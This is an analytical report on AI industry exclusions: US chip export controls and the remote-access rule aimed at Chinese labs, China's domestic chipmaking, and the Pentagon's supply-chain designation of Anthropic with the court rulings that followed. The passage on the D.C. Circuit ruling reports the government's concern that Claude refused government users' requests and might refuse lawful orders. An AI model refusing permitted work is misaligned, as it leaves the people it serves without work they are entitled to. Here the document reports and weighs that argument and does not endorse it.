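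| Agentic AI Foundation | Companies build software around its standards | A better standard that is easy to adopt |
| Stargate | Long contracts, sites and power connections | Partners run out of money, or demand falls |

Early access to a single model is the least durable of these advantages. Preview customers had exclusive access to GPT-5.6 for only 12 days before OpenAI released it to everyone. The advantage could last only if the same companies got access first every time, or if they used the head start to gain something they could keep, such as a large contract. A bank that repairs its software with Mythos keeps the repairs, but its competitors can make the same repairs later.

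Lists that depend on a president can disappear quickly. Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and the next president, who takes office in January 2029, could do the same to Trump's. Officials also cannot easily make the present system compulsory. According to Just Security, courts would immediately block a permit requirement that lacks support in existing law.

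The test behind the framework could outlast the framework itself. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a working licensing system would need such a test. If Congress later created a licensing system, officials would probably start with the existing test, and labs would already have adapted their work to it. The companies that saw the framework in August 2026 would have had years more experience with the rules than anyone else. This is speculative, but it is the clearest way a temporary list could have permanent effects.

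SAFA would become most durable if it acquired FINRA's powers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which opposes Thomas's proposal, notes that membership would be mandatory, the body's rules would "bind members with the force of law", and a government agency could veto those rules. Austin worries instead that SAFA has no supervisor like the SEC. A supervisor could protect competitors from unfair rules, but the law that created one would also make SAFA hard to replace.

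Mandatory membership can still be open to newcomers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, including many small ones, and a broker that meets its standards can join. The greater danger is that three labs write the standards before others can vote on them. SAFA's founders could reduce this risk by making their first rules temporary, as Intelsat's founders did, and letting later members help write the permanent ones.

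## Political exclusions in AI

Access lists make some companies wait a few weeks for a new model, but governments can shut out a company or a whole country for years. The United States and its allies have kept China from buying the best AI chips and the tools to make them. In February 2026, the US defence department moved to cut Anthropic out of its supply chain.

### How the chip controls grew

The Dutch restriction on EUV lithography machines came first. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship one to China, reportedly to SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch let the licence lapse before the machine had shipped. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. If ASML had delivered the machine sooner, SMIC would still have needed ASML's engineers and spare parts to keep it running, so an earlier delivery would probably have changed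 little.

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences, which it would mostly refuse, for exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the tools for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed within the limits, and in October 2023 BIS tightened the limits to cover those too. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, and the Dutch controls covered ASML's more advanced DUV lithography machines.

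In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* extended the restrictions to more chipmaking tools and to the fast memory that AI chips need. A month later, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

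Policy on individual chips changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it reversed that decision. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government got 25% of the revenue. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then changed the default from refusing licences for such chips to reviewing applications case by case.

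*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". Presidents of both parties have kept the main restrictions, so China's overall exclusion does not look like an accident. But which chips Chinese companies could buy in a given month depended much more on particular officials and their changes of mind.

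### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese labs could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described Moonshot looking for Nvidia chips in Europe because American law did not stop cloud companies from selling it computing time. According to Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, Moonshot also faced allegations after releasing Kimi K3 in July that it had used export-controlled Nvidia hardware and improperly extracted capabilities from American models.

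A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

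BIS set the limit low, at 12 million on a scale of processing performance where one H100 scores about 15,800. About 760 H100s would reach it, and they would need more than 12 years to do a training run of 10^26 operations. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one, so a Chinese lab might still rent small amounts of computing power in many unconnected data centres. That would help it serve customers but would hardly help it train a large model.

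The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there might pass them on to China. Buyers with American headquarters are largely exempt. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore build data centres in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, so a policy directed at China also favours the companies that already lead in cloud computing.

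Within days, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's newest chips fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The wider slump in expectations for AI spending may have caused part of that fall. To the extent that the rule caused it, the rule made computing slightly cheaper for Moonshot's competitors.

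### What China has built instead

Chinese factories have made more progress on chips than the 2022 rules were meant to allow. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone whose processor SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process, using DUV machines instead of EUV. Making AI chips in large numbers has been harder. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

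A 910C has about three quarters of the raw speed of an H100, so Huawei's planned 2026 output would equal about 450,000 H100s. That is well under half of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic alone was using at the end of 2025. Other Chinese companies design AI chips, so the country's total is higher. But some of Huawei's earlier chips used processors that TSMC made for an intermediary before discovering they were going to Huawei, so the figures overstate what Chinese factories could do alone.

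The Chinese government is paying for alternatives at every stage. The third round of its main chip investment fund, announced in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. That is a little over half of what Anthropic raised in its listing, although the fund is only one part of China's spending on chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the government was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. This gives those suppliers customers and experience even when a foreign tool is better.

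The same month, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Precise mirrors, which ASML gets from Zeiss, were a major obstacle.

The prototype is the best evidence so far against the view that nobody can reproduce ASML's machines, but printing chips reliably takes more than a light source. At ASML's pace, a machine finished in 2025 would lead to products in 2038. The Chinese team does not need to make a profit, which could save years, but it has to replace suppliers that ASML spent decades developing.

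### A lasting lag or a rival supply chain

On one reading of this record, exclusion keeps China behind for as long as compute decides who leads. Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute was already small and falling, and a compute shortage made Moonshot suspend new subscriptions in July, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Moonshot now expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times.

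The effect of slower releases can be estimated roughly. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the best closed models when Moonshot released its weights. If Moonshot released nothing else for six months, the lag would grow to nine months and average six. With a year between releases, it would grow to 15 months and average nine. At the rate of progress METR measured, the extra three months of average lag mean a 1.8-fold disadvantage in the length of tasks a model can complete. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would reduce the lag, but it would be longer if each new model was also further behind at launch. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar upper figure of nine months.

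Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation, the training of one model on another's output. The new chip rule could delay the release into 2027. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to offset the chip shortage. Losing access to that output as well would leave a lab with fewer ways to make up for the shortage.

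But shortages also push labs to use chips more efficiently. In November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches models with three to four times as many parameters. If such gains continued, they would weaken the argument that a chip shortage locks in China's position, though American labs can use the same methods on far more hardware.

The opposite reading is that exclusion helps create a rival supply chain and eventually ends the excluder's control. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said that tighter restrictions reduce access in the short term but give the Chinese government more reason to speed up domestic chip development. Without the controls, most Chinese labs would presumably have kept buying from Nvidia, and Huawei would have struggled to sell its slower chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wanted to keep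 selling to China, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

The partial reopening in 2025 offers an early test of whether Chinese labs' shift away from Nvidia will outlast the ban. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips, partly to protect domestic suppliers. Each lab that moves its software to Huawei's chips also makes Huawei's next chip easier to adopt. Nvidia might therefore not recover its old position even if the controls ended, and that lasting shift would benefit China, the country the controls were meant to restrain.

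The two readings differ mostly on timing. Huawei's output and the state of the EUV prototype make it unlikely that Chinese factories will match TSMC before 2030, so the controls will probably keep Chinese labs short of compute for the next several years. Over 15 years a complete Chinese supply chain is much more plausible, because China can afford to keep paying for one, much as Britain paid for its own atomic bomb after Congress ended nuclear cooperation.

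The value of a few years of delay depends on whether a lead in AI compounds. If it does, American labs could use the delay to gain an advantage that later Chinese chips could not remove. If followers can keep pace, the United States will have delayed its competitors only temporarily while permanently giving up one of its chipmakers' largest markets.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States has also tried to exclude one of its own leading labs. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Neither side disputes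 these facts, which come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare. It also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The department replied that the military decides how to fight and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

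On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats the company as dangerous and the second treats it as essential.

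More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. But on 4 March, a day after the formal designation was signed, the official negotiating with Anthropic emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The exclusion could therefore easily have been avoided, since another week of negotiation might have produced a contract.

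### Two laws and two opposite rulings

The department issued two designations under different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) distinguished the designation it was contesting in Washington from the one a California court had already blocked in March. By autumn, the company had won one case and lost the other.

| | California | Washington |
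|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Law | A 2010 provision on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Main reason | The measures punished the company for criticising the government | Claude's built-in restrictions could make it fail when the military needed it |

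Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had denied it a fair hearing. The government had officially justified its action in a four-page memo, citing the risk that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that the company could not see how the department used Claude or change a model once the department had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin added that the department was free to choose its suppliers but had gone far beyond that.

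In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted a different argument from the government and concluded that the department could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, and the two sides had disagreed about whether Anthropic's contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. On free speech, the majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

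The fear of refusals is more convincing than the fear of sabotage, because a model trained to avoid harm might well refuse a lawful military order. But the best-documented refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not the national security version. Anthropic had resolved the problem with the agency. Other labs also train their models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If that opacity is enough to justify an exclusion, the government could exclude any AI company it no longer trusts.

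CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for government contractors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the court the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

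Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Lin's ruling barred the government from enforcing the measures meant to cut Anthropic off from federal business, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The appeals court's decision still lets the defence department keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors supply. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the president's side in three major cases since 2018.

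### What the designation cost Anthropic

Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department, NASA and other federal agencies began removing Claude or blocking access to it. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The Pentagon found another supplier within hours of the ban, when OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

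The commercial damage was small compared with Anthropic's growth. Revenue rose about 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026. The $200 million agreement was worth at most about $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of the third-quarter total. The company also completed its record listing while the appeals court's ruling was in force. Some customers may still have stayed away because of the designation, but we can't tell how many from revenue figures.

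The government soon wanted Anthropic's newest model. In April, while the designation was still in dispute, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Anthropic's lead in model quality gave it some protection that a weaker lab would not have had.

Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic with much more than the loss of government contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. If they had obeyed a ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, the company would have lost most of its computers and the cloud platforms that bring in 44% of its revenue. Other customers could not have made up for the loss of those suppliers in time. The formal designation was narrower, and Lin held that Hegseth had no legal power to impose the broader ban. The court in California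 first blocked the measures on 26 March, 27 days after the announcement.

This is the closest any government has come to removing a leading American lab from the frontier, and a court, rather than competition, stopped the attempt. A startup without Anthropic's money might not have been able to bring two lawsuits at once or reassure its suppliers while waiting for a ruling.

### Which exclusion is more likely to last

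| | China's exclusion | Anthropic's exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What the party lost | Advanced chips and chipmaking tools | A government customer |
| Time in force by December 2026 | About seven years for EUV, four for AI chips | Nine months, and now only in part |
| Legal protection for the excluded party | Very little | Constitutional rights and access to the courts |
| Who can reverse it | The US and Dutch governments | Courts, the secretary of war or a president |
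| Substitute | Partial for chips, none in production for EUV | Other customers, almost at once |

China's exclusion is legally more durable. US law exempts most export control decisions from the usual court challenges, and a Chinese company has no constitutional right to buy an American chip. An administration can still change the rules quickly, as Trump did with the H20, but Congress could make that harder, and on 3 December it was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. The Dutch government would also have to agree before ASML could sell EUV machines to China, so a friendlier American president could not restore access alone.

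Anthropic's exclusion could end if the full appeals court overturns the September ruling, if Hegseth or a successor withdraws the designation, or if the company accepts the department's terms. The next president would have little reason to defend a personal quarrel from 2026. But the law behind the Washington ruling would remain, and a later administration could use it against another lab.

Even if the designation ends, Anthropic may not regain its former place in military work. Defence contractors will have built and tested their systems around rival models, and officials will have learned to use them. Anthropic's original security clearance took 18 months of vetting. A dispute that might have been settled in March could affect the military's choice of lab for years.

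For now, the defence department buys too little AI to decide which lab leads the whole industry. A government that bought much more AI, or controlled access to power and chips more directly, would have much more influence over the labs. Chip controls have already given the US government that kind of influence over Chinese labs, because Moonshot can find new customers far more easily than it can find a supplier to replace Nvidia.
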